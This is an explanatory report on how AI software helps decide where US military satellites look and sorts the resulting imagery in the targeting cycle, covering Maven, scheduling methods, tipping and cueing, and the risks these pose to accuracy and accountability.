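# AI-assisted satellite tasking and imagery triage in military targeting: speed, accuracy and accountability

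## How satellite images enter a strike decision

Satellite tasking means deciding which places to image, when, and with which satellite and sensor. Imagery triage means using software to sort the resulting images so that people look first at the ones likely to matter. Armed forces use both in the targeting cycle, which runs from setting aims and finding targets to striking them and assessing the result. A satellite image usually enters this cycle early, and many people handle it or reason from it before a commander approves a strike.

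The US version of the cycle is the best documented. The main public account is a manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). A status sheet from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2025) lists current joint publications as readable only with a military access card, so outsiders cannot readily consult a newer edition. The outline seems to have stayed the same, though, since the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) covers the same six phases and checks.

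### One target, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse outside a port may shelter mobile missile launchers. The joint force commander, who is in charge of the operation, wants to stop missile attacks on shipping. The commander's intelligence staff, the J-2, turns that aim into questions, including whether launchers use the warehouse.

A satellite image might resolve the question, but the J-2 does not control the satellites. *NRO Director*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Christopher Scolese, head of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs the US spy satellites. He said the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the Pentagon's imagery and mapping agency, gathers requests from military commands and intelligence agencies and ranks them, as the National Security Agency does for intercepted signals; "then we go off and manage the constellation."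 The statute on govinfo, the US government's publishing service, places the Director of National Intelligence above these agencies in this process. The director approves requests for national imagery satellites, ranks them and resolves conflicts, unless the president directs otherwise or the director and the defense secretary agree on another arrangement.

Requests for commercial satellite images follow a similar route. Under the *Commercial Space Protection Tri-Seal Strategic Framework* (2023), from U.S. Space Command, the NGA and the NRO, the NRO signs the contracts and the NGA decides which requests the companies' satellites serve first. The Space Force also supplies commands with products from commercial imagery, and in May 2025 it signed an agreement with the NGA to avoid duplicating each other's work. Requests for images of the warehouse therefore compete with other requests for satellite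 time, and planners increasingly use software to decide between them.

After the image reaches the ground, the NGA processes it and passes it on. A computer-vision model may draw boxes around objects in the image before an analyst opens it. Each box, called a detection, marks where the model has predicted a particular kind of object. Suppose the model marks three launchers beside the warehouse, and the analyst agrees.

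That does not yet make the warehouse a target. The Joint Chiefs define a target as something that "performs a function for the adversary". A picture from above shows a building's shape and position, but targeting staff mostly have to infer its function from other evidence, such as intercepted messages or months of earlier images, which they collect in an electronic target folder. According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*, the folder should establish, for example, that a building is an insurgent arms cache and not a general store that only civilians visit. Certified analysts also measure, in three dimensions, the exact point where a precision weapon should hit.

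A satellite image can also influence a strike decision by drawing attention to a site. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the monitoring group Airwars, describes a fictional strike based on real technologies. Algorithms flag twelve sites of unusual activity in satellite images, and the army designates all twelve as potential targets. Unmarked trucks come and go at one of them, a disused community center. Most of what follows relies on phone data, a machine translation and drone video. A fictional case cannot show how often this happens, but it is plausible that a weak clue in a satellite image could lead people to watch one building closely and then view everything they find there with suspicion.

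### The checks before a strike

Once the folder is complete enough, the warehouse becomes a candidate target, and intelligence agencies may vet it by checking that the information behind the proposal is accurate. According to Popular Science, the agencies that vet targets are the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the NGA. All but the CIA are listed as part of the Defense Department (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so the vetting is only partly independent of the department.

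Vetting is also optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that the commander thinks are easy to mischaracterize, or that may serve civilians as well as the enemy. They write that vetting "should not be a universal requirement for all targets", because it would strain the agencies and take attention from the risky cases. Their manual is not quite consistent on this, since elsewhere it describes planned targets as "properly vetted and validated", as though all of them went through both. An unfavorable answer does not stop a strike, but it tells the commander how uncertain the case is. In a separate manual on target development, the Joint Chiefs warn in bold type that failures of diligence can, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies (Aftergood, 2016, *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*).

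Next, a board or similar body validates the target by confirming that it serves the commander's aims and that striking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. The warehouse then goes onto a target list, with or without restrictions on how forces may attack it.

Staff also consult the no-strike list, a register of places, such as schools and hospitals, that are protected from attack. The J-2 maintains the list and is supposed to update it continuously. Checking a target against the list can identify a protected place only if someone has entered it with the correct location and current use. If a school opened next to the warehouse last year and nobody registered it, the check will miss it, even though the law still protects the school.

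Trained staff then estimate the harm each weapon under consideration would cause to civilians and civilian property. If they expect the harm to exceed a set threshold, the decision goes to the defense secretary or the president. The Joint Chiefs say nobody should decide such cases "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process."

The air, land and sea commanders nominate targets for a coming period. A coordination board, often led by the deputy commander or the head of the operations staff (the J-3), reviews the ranked list with advice from military lawyers. The joint force commander then approves the list or delegates the approval. Units plan and carry out the mission. Afterwards, the J-2 coordinates the collection of new imagery and other intelligence so that analysts can judge the damage, the weapon's performance, any harm to civilians, and whether to strike again. For the warehouse,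 that may well mean asking the NGA for another image.

### Deliberate and dynamic targets

The warehouse is a deliberate target because staff developed it in advance and keep it on a list. A launcher that drives out of the warehouse onto the coast road at noon is a dynamic target. Military forces find or confirm such targets during operations and strike them at short notice, typically within the current 24-hour period.

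For dynamic targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff prescribe a shorter, six-step process: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. One sensor detects the launcher, and others confirm what it is and where. Sensors keep it in view while staff validate the target, check restrictions such as the no-strike list, and choose a weapon. The strike follows, then an initial assessment of the result. The same standards of diligence apply in principle, though the Joint Chiefs accept that staff may know such a target in less detail when they strike it. If a single aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, finding and fixing can happen almost at once, with a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process."

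The two categories overlap. Staff may plan a strike in advance and hold it until the target appears, and a site that has been on a list for months may become urgent overnight. The distinction is still useful because the ways software can help or fail differ between the two kinds of target.

The main difficulty with deliberate targets is the volume of material. Software can search archives, compare images over time and help staff keep thousands of target folders in order, but the information may be out of date. If the launchers left a site two years ago and a furniture importer moved in, every later step relies on an outdated record, and faster processing only gets that record to the commander sooner. The Joint Chiefs partly address this problem by saying that intelligence agencies should have another chance to raise their concerns, especially when much time has passed since the target was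 validated.

With dynamic targets, the difficulty is latency, the time it takes for requested information to reach the person who decides. Automatic detection can shorten it, and so can tipping and cueing, which means using one sensor's detection to direct another sensor to the same place. The danger is that a mark is wrong and there are only minutes to question it, or that the mark is correct but the vehicle has since moved. A more accurate detection model would help with a fuel truck that looks like a launcher, but much less with the furniture importer, whose building may look the same from above as it did before.

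### Why the Pentagon wanted automation

In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a company that sells satellite images, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day's images from its satellites. The figure appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar alone would take about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year. This is a vendor's rough estimate and is four years old, though the fleet has grown since.

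Most of that imagery is presumably of no use to commanders. Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, said in an interview reported by Defense Daily that the government's main contract supplied 10,000 commercial images a week. The agency later explained that this counted only "operationally relevant" images, so the two figures measure different things. Someone still has to find the relevant images among all those collected, and the Pentagon wanted machines to do much of that sorting.

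The effort began with drone video rather than satellite images. According to CSIS, US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than they had trained analysts to watch, and some footage was never seen. In 2017 the Pentagon founded Project Maven to apply AI to the problem. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main industry partner. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led the project, recalled that people had spent about 97 percent of their time getting data together and 3 percent analyzing it. His figures are recollections rather than measurements, but the imbalance explains why the project expanded from recognizing objects to connecting databases.

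In 2022 the Biden administration split the work. The NGA took over imagery, including the production of computer-vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the software platform and ran its text functions. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that oversight of the platform move fully to that office and that the platform become a program of record, a formally approved program with its own place in the budget. The department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to a notice that Newsroom America relayed.

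### Two things called Maven

News reports often use "Maven" for two things. The Maven detection models use computer vision to mark objects in satellite images and drone video. The Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir, displays those detections alongside other data and supports strike planning. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version of the system in 2024, according to a count that CSIS cites.

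Confusing the models with the platform leads to bad inferences. A test of the models does not measure the platform's performance. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran, but that number does not isolate what satellite images contributed.

Yellow boxes on the platform's map mark possible targets, and blue marks friendly forces and no-strike zones. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detection, and the software compares the aircraft or other weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same interface. The platform is therefore a decision support system, meaning software that informs or recommends while a person formally decides.

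Stanley has said that staff previously needed eight or nine systems for this and moved detections between them by hand. In September 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) gave the number of systems replaced as "six, eight, ten". Harper reports about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. CSIS holds that the platform can speed up decisions without loss of rigor, but its figures measure output and staffing, not accuracy. The design does not eliminate vetting or the lawyer's advice, but working on a single screen removes slow transfers between systems, some of which may have given another person a reason to look at the target.

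Language models were added later. They work on the output of the vision models and other sources rather than marking launchers themselves. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the NGA, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections, identify patterns across time, help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and develop possible courses of action. Palantir's tools let users ask questions in ordinary language, analyze documents they upload and set up assistants for particular jobs. One tool helps staff work through the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. Language models also add a risk that is hard to measure from outside. People may not recognize a mistaken detection as a machine's guess when it appears in a fluent summary instead of as a box on an image.

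Until recently, the Maven Smart System's underlying model was Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk. By September the department was preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreements to supply models on classified networks, but when CSIS wrote, it was unclear which of them, if any, would supply the model for Maven.

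### What outsiders can know

Public evidence on how well this process works comes from several sources. Agencies and companies publish technical descriptions, and the military reports some results from exercises. Psychologists and other researchers run experiments on how people make decisions with a machine's advice. There are also strike records from recent wars, and inquiries into a mistaken strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

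Secrecy limits all of this evidence. CSIS drew part of its account of the Maven platform from unpublished Palantir documents, which readers cannot check. Stanley gave the number of targets struck in Iran without saying how many were errors. Experiments avoid classification, but usually because participants work with invented cases instead of real intelligence. Maven began with drone video and grew into a platform for every kind of data, so much of the evidence concerns video or the whole system rather than satellite images specifically.

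## How software decides where satellites look

Choosing between competing requests for satellite time is a scheduling problem that engineers have worked on for about three decades, mostly for civilian satellites. Military schedulers are largely secret, but orbits, batteries and clouds constrain them in the same way, so the civilian research is a fair guide to what they have to do.

### Choosing which requests to serve

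An imaging request specifies a place, the shape of the area, an earliest time, a deadline and a priority, according to *Earth Observation Satellite Scheduling Models*, a survey by Caleiras, Nascimento and Moniz (2026). A satellite can photograph the place only while passing within view of it, which in low orbit lasts a few minutes at a time. Between two images the satellite has to turn and steady itself. Under the formula the survey reports as the most widely used, a 45-degree turn takes 32.5 seconds, during which a satellite in low orbit travels more than 200 kilometers. Taking one picture can therefore mean missing another nearby. Images also take up memory until the satellite passes a ground station that can receive them, and every image and turn uses energy.

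The scheduler's job is to find the set of requests with the greatest total value:

maximize v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ

Here v is the value of a request, and x is 1 if the schedule includes the request and 0 if not. The satellite must take each image within a viewing window and before the image's deadline. It also needs enough time to turn, enough energy and memory, and a ground-station contact to send the image down. *Edge Intelligence for Satellite-based Earth Observation* (2026) uses a yes-or-no formula of this kind and bases the value of an image on its sharpness.

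An obvious method is to schedule the most valuable request first, in the earliest available slot. This "greedy" method can miss the best schedule even in a tiny case. In the invented example below, a satellite makes two passes and has time for one image on each.

| Request | Value | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port | 10 | in view | in view |
| Airfield | 8 | in view | too late for the deadline |
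| Rail yard | 3 | out of view | in view |

The greedy method images the port on the first pass, which leaves only the rail yard for the second and gives a total of 13. Imaging the airfield first and the port second gives a total of 18.

Cloud can change which schedule is better. If there is a 60 percent chance that cloud will hide the port on the second pass, trying to image it then is worth only 4 on average. The patient schedule's average score falls to 12, which is lower than the greedy one's. *Efficient Policy Learning with Hybrid Evaluation-Based Genetic Programming* (2026) handles such uncertainty by maximizing the average result over many possible conditions. A radar satellite would avoid the problem, because radar works through cloud and at night, but there may not be one within reach.

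With hundreds of satellites, nobody can compare every possible schedule. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method finds the best answer quickly in every large case. *Optimizing Earth Observation Satellite Schedules under Unknown Operational Constraints* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the time a satellite needs to turn between images, which depends on the order in which it takes them. Good schedules are much easier to find than perfect ones. The software in *A Constraint Programming Model for the Super-Agile Earth Observation Satellite Imaging Scheduling* (2026) could prove that a schedule was the best possible in small cases. It could not always do so in larger ones, but it still came close to the best schedule within seconds. That model left out energy and memory limits, so real cases are harder. Researchers have since added a language model to the search, in *Large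 Language Model-Assisted Adaptive Heuristic Search for Agile Earth Observation Satellite Scheduling* (2026). Computing time probably isn't the main source of delay for most images, though.

The values are more open to dispute than the arithmetic. *EOS-Bench* (2026), a set of test problems for schedulers, lists coverage, profit, fairness and responsiveness as competing aims. A schedule that maximizes only total value can be optimal and still leave a low-priority command without images for weeks. People set the values, in the US system mainly through the NGA's ranking of requests. If someone gave the port a 10 when it deserved a 4, even a better optimizer will maximize a total that includes the error.

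### Tipping and cueing

So far a person has made each request. In tipping and cueing, a find from another sensor creates it.

A satellite that listens for radio signals might pick up a transmission of the kind missile crews use, coming from near the warehouse. Software compares the signal with what is normal for the area. If the difference exceeds a set threshold, the software issues a tip with a place, a time and a priority score. It then turns the tip into an imaging request, called a cue, which specifies the type of sensor, the sharpness needed and how quickly the image will lose its value. The scheduler fits the request in, often by delaying or dropping another. When the new image arrives, a detection model searches it for launchers. Any match goes to an analyst and may prompt more images. If the model finds nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because the launcher may have driven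 off or be under a roof, the location estimated from the radio signal may have been a kilometer off, or there may never have been a launcher.

*An Automated Tip-and-Cue Framework for Optimized Satellite Tasking and Visual Intelligence* (Weissman, Ivry and Cohen, 2025) describes a system that automates the whole sequence and demonstrates it on ships off the US East Coast, not on military targets. Ships broadcast their positions by radio, and a model predicts where each ship should be next. If the error in that prediction exceeds a threshold, the system issues a tip. The tip's priority score has one part for urgency and one for the size of the error. The second part is 1 minus the threshold divided by the error, so an error of twice the threshold scores 0.5 and an error of ten times the threshold scores 0.9.

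An image can lose value the longer after the tip it is taken. At the slowest decay rate that Weissman and colleagues plot, 0.3 per hour, an image taken two hours after the tip is worth 55 percent of one taken immediately. At their fastest rate, 1 per hour, it is worth 14 percent. When the image arrives, software compares it with earlier images of the same place and treats a large enough change as a new tip.

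### When satellites keep going back to the same places

That last step creates a feedback loop in which past finds help decide where the satellites look next. For example, two valleys might hide the same number of launchers, but an early tip leads planners to image the first nine times a week and the second only once. If every image is equally likely to reveal a launcher, the first valley will yield nine times as many finds. A scheduler that sets priorities by past finds would then image the first valley still more often, although it hides no more launchers than the second.

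Frequent imaging also makes it more likely that a harmless site will be falsely marked as suspicious, a risk that unphotographed sites don't face. If a detection model wrongly marks a launcher in 2 percent of its images of an ordinary depot, the chance of at least one false mark rises from 2 percent with one image to 64 percent with fifty, assuming the errors are independent. The true figure would probably be lower, because pictures of the same roof tend to produce the same errors.

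An image that shows no target is also evidence. If planners think there is a 50 percent chance that a launcher is at a site, and an image would reveal it seven times out of ten, one blank image should lower that probability to about 23 percent. This happens only if somebody records the blank image and lowers the site's priority. If planners usually respond to a blank image by ordering another, the site can remain under suspicion indefinitely.

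Information about places rated quiet gets old. A factory can close there, or a school can open, without a satellite photographing the change. *Scheduling Agile Earth Observation Satellites with Onboard Processing and Real-Time Monitoring* (2025) offers a partial remedy by making the value of an image depend partly on the age of the last information. In the formula above, v for a neglected place would rise until the scheduler assigned a satellite to it. That would leave fewer images for other places, which a commander in the middle of a war may not want to accept. A new image helps only if somebody uses it to correct the target folder or the no-strike list. Out-of-date imagery is one of the issues in the Minab school strike.

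### Sentient and the 200 satellites

The NRO's Sentient is the US program that most resembles this loop. In 2019 the agency released several partly redacted documents about it. In talking points dated September 2016, the NRO (2019) described a research and development program to process data, work out what the data mean and what is missing, coordinate satellites to fill the gaps, and present the results to people. Analysts were to stay involved throughout, while tasking, collection and processing ran "at machine speed."

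The NRO's *Sentient Program* (2019) describes Sentient more fully, as an automated tipping and cueing system with a screen where analysts can follow its decisions. The agency also offered training on opening a Sentient account and monitoring its alerts. So some analysts outside the development team were probably using it, even though the NRO still classed it as research.

The feedback problem applies to Sentient. The aims in the NRO's *Sentient Program White Paper* (2019) include cataloging normal patterns, detecting departures from them, and using accumulated knowledge to steer the satellites. These aims make sense when satellites are scarce, but a catalog of normal behavior is reliable only for places the satellites have watched often enough. The released documents do not explain whether Sentient also samples places that nobody suspects, and they are too old to show how widely the NRO uses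 it now.

The NRO's more recent ambition is better documented. In September 2025, Scolese told a conference that the agency had launched more than 200 satellites in 24 to 30 months, and Breaking Defense's *NRO needs AI to manage more than 200 (and counting) satellites* reports that traditional ground control could no longer manage them efficiently. Scolese wanted users to be able to ask in plain English how many ships are in the Taiwan Strait. Software would choose the satellites, point them, and combine the results into one report. Such a question doesn't specify, for example, whether fishing boats count, which an analyst would normally settle with the person asking.

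The NRO has not announced that it has reached this goal. It has the largest government satellite fleet in US history but still has to turn down some requests. In a *Statement for the Record* in March 2026, its principal deputy director, William Adkins, told Congress that the agency was working with partners to optimize the tasking of its "considerable, but still finite collection systems."

### Where the hours go

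Speeding up one step shortens the total wait only by the time that step used to take. The figures here are invented.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Approval of the request | 240 |
| Wait for a satellite pass | 180 |
| Downlink to a ground station | 30 |
| Processing | 20 |
| Image analysis | 60 |
| Vetting | 120 |
| **Total** | **650** |

A detection model that cuts image analysis from 60 minutes to 2 reduces the total time to 592 minutes, a saving of about 9 percent. Halving the approval time would save about twice as much. The model saves a larger share of the total when the other steps are faster. If quicker approval and a larger fleet had already cut the first two steps to a combined 50 minutes, the total without the model would be 280 minutes, and the model would save 21 percent of it.

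The example slightly understates how much time detection models can save, since it assumes that an analyst opens the image straight away. If images wait in a queue for a day, software that moves the right one to the front saves far more than an hour. Vetting is the easiest step to shorten on paper, because skipping it takes only a decision, with no new satellite or software. The two hours saved would count the same as any others in a statistic about speed.

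Published times for real programs are therefore hard to compare, because each may start and stop the clock at a different step.

### Buying answers from companies

The Space Force already has one program meant to get around slow approvals, called Tactical Surveillance, Reconnaissance and Tracking (TacSRT). It grew out of complaints from US Africa Command in 2023 that intelligence arrived too slowly. Troops submit a question, such as whether there are vehicles in a certain area, and companies compete to answer it with commercial images and analysis. Payload's *How Commercial Space Helps Space Force Keep Troops In the Know* reports that the program had finished 525 products by the end of March 2025, including more than 50 for the US withdrawal from Niger in 2024.

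In Niger, the shortest time from taking an image to delivering the product was 1.5 hours. The program's general goal of 24 to 72 hours also covers the time needed to submit the question, choose a company and wait for a satellite.

Neither measures how fast anyone can strike. According to Payload, the rules explicitly exclude targeting. Breaking Defense's *NGA, Space Force ink accord on responsibilities for buying commercial ISR* (2025) quotes the head of the Space Force, Gen. Chance Saltzman, as saying that such quickly made products "will often lack analytical rigor" and that using them for targeting would be "a bridge too far." In practice, it may be hard to keep these products separate from targeting. A commander who learns from TacSRT that trucks are gathering at a depot can ask the NGA for a closer look, and the depot may then end up in a target folder.

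The purchasing process has itself caused delays. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, examined it in *National Security Space* (2026), a review of commercial space data. Military customers used to convert their funds into credits and spend these on an online marketplace, but in May 2024 military lawyers objected that nobody had authority to do this. Under the replacement, which started that December, contracting officers had to confirm that each price was fair. Priority and emergency products were supposed to arrive in under 72 hours, but officials expected purchases for TacSRT to take four to six weeks regardless of urgency, a delay that makes an hour saved on image analysis matter little.

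In December 2025 the government's contracting agency pre-approved three classes of TacSRT product, each with a maximum price. The cheapest uses only existing images, the middle one adds up to 20 new images, and the most expensive adds more than 20, with optional emergency delivery within 24 hours. Officials told GAO that good planning had since helped them avoid delays, but they had only just begun to track purchase times in March 2026, so their claim is based on impressions rather than measured times.

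GAO's main recommendation was to tell Space Force officials about an informal working group that already coordinates purchases of commercial data across the government. Some of the officials who needed the group did not know it existed, and they hesitated to use data that colleagues had already paid for. The Pentagon agreed with the recommendation.

Commercial satellites are also not always available. One US company told the auditors that it temporarily stopped customers from ordering images of the Middle East in February 2026 to protect US military interests. The company said it worked with the NRO the next month on changes that limited access to the images and their publication. These restrictions may have made it harder for outsiders to check strikes in the region.

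### Who tasks the moving-target satellites

In 2022 the GAO asked the Pentagon to clarify who is responsible for acquiring commercial satellite images. The Pentagon agreed but had not done so by March 2026. A related dispute concerns government satellites that use radar to track vehicles and ships in near real time.

The Air Force used to track moving ground targets with JSTARS aircraft, which it has retired. Breaking Defense's *GMTI emerges as new front in Space Force-NGA turf battle* (2024) described a plan for the satellites that would replace them. The NRO would operate the satellites, and Space Force staff would manage their tasking on behalf of military commands. The satellites could send tracks and coordinates directly to ground stations and even to fighter aircraft. The NGA would lose its usual place between the satellites and the commands.

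The Space Force's main argument for change is speed. Supporters add that strict rationing made sense when there were only a few satellites, but makes less sense with hundreds. In 2023, Senate appropriators also worried that the existing system's priorities "may not best suit Combatant Commander needs" (Defense Daily). Whitworth, the NGA's director at the time, rejected the criticism. He said his inbox would be full of emails if the agency were failing (Defense One, 2024), and called its reputation as a gatekeeper a "myth" (SpaceNews). An empty inbox is weak evidence, however, because Africa Command took its complaints about slow intelligence to the Space Force.

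A better argument for the NGA's side, which a White House official made to Breaking Defense, is that data sent directly to a fighter aircraft also have to reach everyone else who needs them, from the president to the CIA and embassies. Central tasking can also move spare capacity to wherever it is most useful. That advantage may be smaller than it sounds for satellites in low orbit, because one over the Pacific cannot look at Europe. But memory, energy and ground-station time used for one region may not be available for the next.

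By August 2025 the Space Force had a more detailed plan. Lt. Gen. DeAnna Burt, its operations chief, said in Defense Daily's *GMTI Satellites to Launch in Next Year, Preceding AMTI for Space Force* that each regional commander would receive an allocation and task the satellites directly, machine to machine. A global squadron would divide the allocation on behalf of the Joint Staff. The first satellites were to launch over the following year, according to *Space Force preps infrastructure, operators for target-tracking mission* (Albon, 2025).

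Some of this now exists. Machi (2026) reported in *NRO Confirms Its LEO-Based Constellation Supports GMTI Mission* that the NRO says its low-orbit fleet supports the mission of tracking moving ground targets. The Space Force activated its first squadron for this work, the 77th Surveillance Squadron, on July 31, 2026. The squadron is temporarily based in North Dakota and, if the budget passes, will have 45 positions in 2027 and 61 in 2028, according to Ayre (2026), in *Space Delta 7 Activates 77th Surveillance Squadron*. Ayre, who writes for the Space Force, describes continuous worldwide tracking by hundreds of satellites as a future capability. The Pentagon has requested $1.1 billion for fiscal 2027 to keep buying the ground-tracking satellites, and SpaceNews' *Pentagon budget affirms Space Force role tracking moving targets from orbit* describes the aircraft-tracking version as less advanced.

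The outcome of the argument over tasking is less clear. *How NRO, NGA & Space Force Finally Settled Their Commercial ISR Dispute* (Collins, 2026) covers the moving-target dispute as well as the commercial one, but both of the 2025 agreements it describes deal with commercial products. On the day of the second agreement, Saltzman still called the relationship with the NRO and the NGA "more of a work in progress" (*Remarks by Chief of Space Operations Gen. Chance Saltzman*). For now, staff from the NGA and the Space Force sit side by side in a joint center at NGA headquarters and balance requests together, according to the NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham (*Testimony of Mr. Brett Markham*, 2026). It is not public whether a regional command can task a moving-target satellite without the NGA's agreement.

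### Trials in Ukraine

In an experiment run by Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence, Ukrainian soldiers ordered satellite images from handheld devices and received them directly, bypassing central intelligence staff. They used the images to find targets, struck them, and ordered new images to assess the damage. Vantor executive Susanne Hake said in SpaceNews' *Ukrainian forces test direct-to-device satellite imagery for frontline troops* that targeting cycles had shrunk from days to hours. Her summary comes from the seller and includes no count of strikes or errors.

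Two different 15-minute figures come from these trials. Vantor is testing tools with the goal of completing the whole process, from tasking to delivery, in under 15 minutes. The other figure is a reported result that covers only the time after the satellite takes the picture. Khomenko writes in *Ukraine Sends Satellite Intelligence Straight to Soldiers' Phones, Bypassing HQ*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report from June 2026, that images reach troops about 15 minutes after capture.

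The difference is large because of the wait for a pass. Vantor says its ten satellites can revisit a place 12 to 15 times a day. If the passes were evenly spaced, there would be one every 96 to 120 minutes, and a soldier who asked at a random moment would wait 48 to 60 minutes on average. Only about one request in six to eight would be followed by a pass within 15 minutes, not counting delivery time. With this fleet, the goal is realistic for a well-timed request but not for a typical one.

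Khomenko also reports that the system cut the time to identify and strike targets by nearly 90 percent. Much of the reduction probably came from skipping a central review in Kyiv, which could take hours or days. Some of that time was presumably spent waiting, but some may have been spent checking the information. It is unclear how far the frontline units replaced those checks with their own. In one case, radio signals pointed to a Russian command post under dense trees, and drones could not see through the leaves to confirm it. Satellite images showed the outlines of armored vehicles, and the Ukrainians watched the site for several days before attacking.

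## How software sorts images and marks possible targets

Even when a satellite image arrives quickly, someone still has to find the few things in it that matter. In *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction*, Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues (2026) tested AI ship detection on 68 commercial images of harbors, canals and busy coasts. The average image had 290 million pixels, enough to fill about 140 ordinary computer screens at full detail. Military software probably has to search images in much the same way.

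### From raw image to review queue

Software first reduces blur and noise in the image, then aligns it with a reference image so that each pixel matches a place on the ground. Mistakes at this stage carry through to the end. If the alignment puts the scene 10 meters too far east, every mark on it will be off by the same amount.

A whole scene is too large for a detection model to process at once, so software cuts it into square tiles. Goudemant and colleagues used tiles of 1,024 pixels a side. At half a meter per pixel, each tile covers about 500 meters a side, and a launcher 12 meters long and 3 meters wide takes up only 24 pixels by 6. Tile edges cut some objects in two, so some systems overlap their tiles.

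The detection model then examines each tile. To train it, people draw boxes around objects in thousands of images and name each object, and a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its boxes and names come close to theirs. Labeling the images takes a lot of labor, and the NGA planned to spend more than $700 million on it, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push* (2024). The trained model returns a box, a name from a fixed list and a score between 0 and 1 for each object it finds.

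A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80 percent chance of being right only if someone has checked the scores against real results in conditions like the current ones. Goudemant and colleagues converted their model to simpler arithmetic so that it could run on a chip that engineers have evaluated for use in space. The converted model gave lower scores to three-quarters of the ships that both versions found in the same images.

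Someone also has to choose a threshold, the lowest score at which the software keeps a detection. The analyst does not see detections that score below it.

Software can also compare the new image with earlier ones of the same place, which is called change detection. The simplest method subtracts one aligned image from the other and marks the large differences. Shadows, snow and harvested fields also cause differences, so a useful system has to ignore most differences. Another method compares detections instead of pixels. The system in *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) stores each detection with its type, date, time, sensor and location, which lets users count objects over time. An analyst may want to look at a warehouse that usually has three trucks outside and today has eleven. Maxar (2025) announced a contract to supply the NGA with detections for this kind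 of counting, mainly of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars.

Markham, the NGA's deputy director, told Congress in March 2026 that change detection and similar software did about 30 percent of the agency's "basic analytic work", a category he did not define. Vance (2026), in *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions*, reported that the agency was looking for commercial AI to detect changes worldwide in support of its basic geographic data. Such a system might flag a new building beside a military site before anyone has checked whether the building belongs on the no-strike list.

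The next step is to merge the detections with other data. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes models that combine ordinary images with radar, infrared, text reports and data about signals. When software merges these sources, it can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a radio signal near the warehouse leads planners to raise their estimate of the chance that launchers are there, and so to order an image. If the software adds the signal again when the image arrives, it will overstate the evidence for a launcher.

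Finally, the software ranks the results for review. In May 2025 the NGA's models were producing millions of detections a day, according to Whitworth (2025), then the agency's director, in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*. Reviewing one million detections for 30 seconds each would take more than 1,000 analysts a full eight-hour shift. For many detections, the ranking therefore probably determines whether anyone looks at them.

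### Sorting images on the satellite

Satellites can do some of this work in orbit. They can take more pictures than they have time to send down, and most of the pixels show empty sea or desert. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026) proposes that small satellites searching for aircraft send only coordinates, a confidence level and a time, which take up a few kilobytes instead of gigabytes. *Fast Instinct, Slow Reason* (2026) applies a similar idea to satellite video. The satellite sends a short summary of every sequence, and a clip only if the software flags something.

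According to the aircraft proposal, the delay before a decision would fall from hours or days to fractions of a second, but that is roughly how long the model takes to run. The alert still can't be sent until a ground station or relay satellite is within reach, and a person then has to act on it.

Goudemant and colleagues estimated how many ships would be missed with different ways of saving data. They measured their model's error rates on test tiles and applied those rates to all 68 scenes.

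| What the satellite sends | Data per average scene | Ships lost |
|---|---|---|
| Box, type and score only | 0.004 MB | 17% |
| A small picture around each detection | 37 MB | 17% |
| Every tile with a detection | 374 MB | 2% |
| Whole scene, with the background heavily compressed | 100 MB | none, but 17% appear only in the compressed part |
| Whole scene | 1,304 MB | none |

Sending whole tiles works well in a harbor because a ship the model misses often shares a tile with one it finds. On the open sea, where a tile usually holds a single ship, Goudemant and colleagues expect that sending tiles would lose about as many ships as sending small pictures does. A lone launcher in a desert is more like a ship on the open sea than a ship in a harbor.

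The cheapest option is to send the analyst only a box, a label and a score. Without the image, the analyst can't look at the object and dispute the label.

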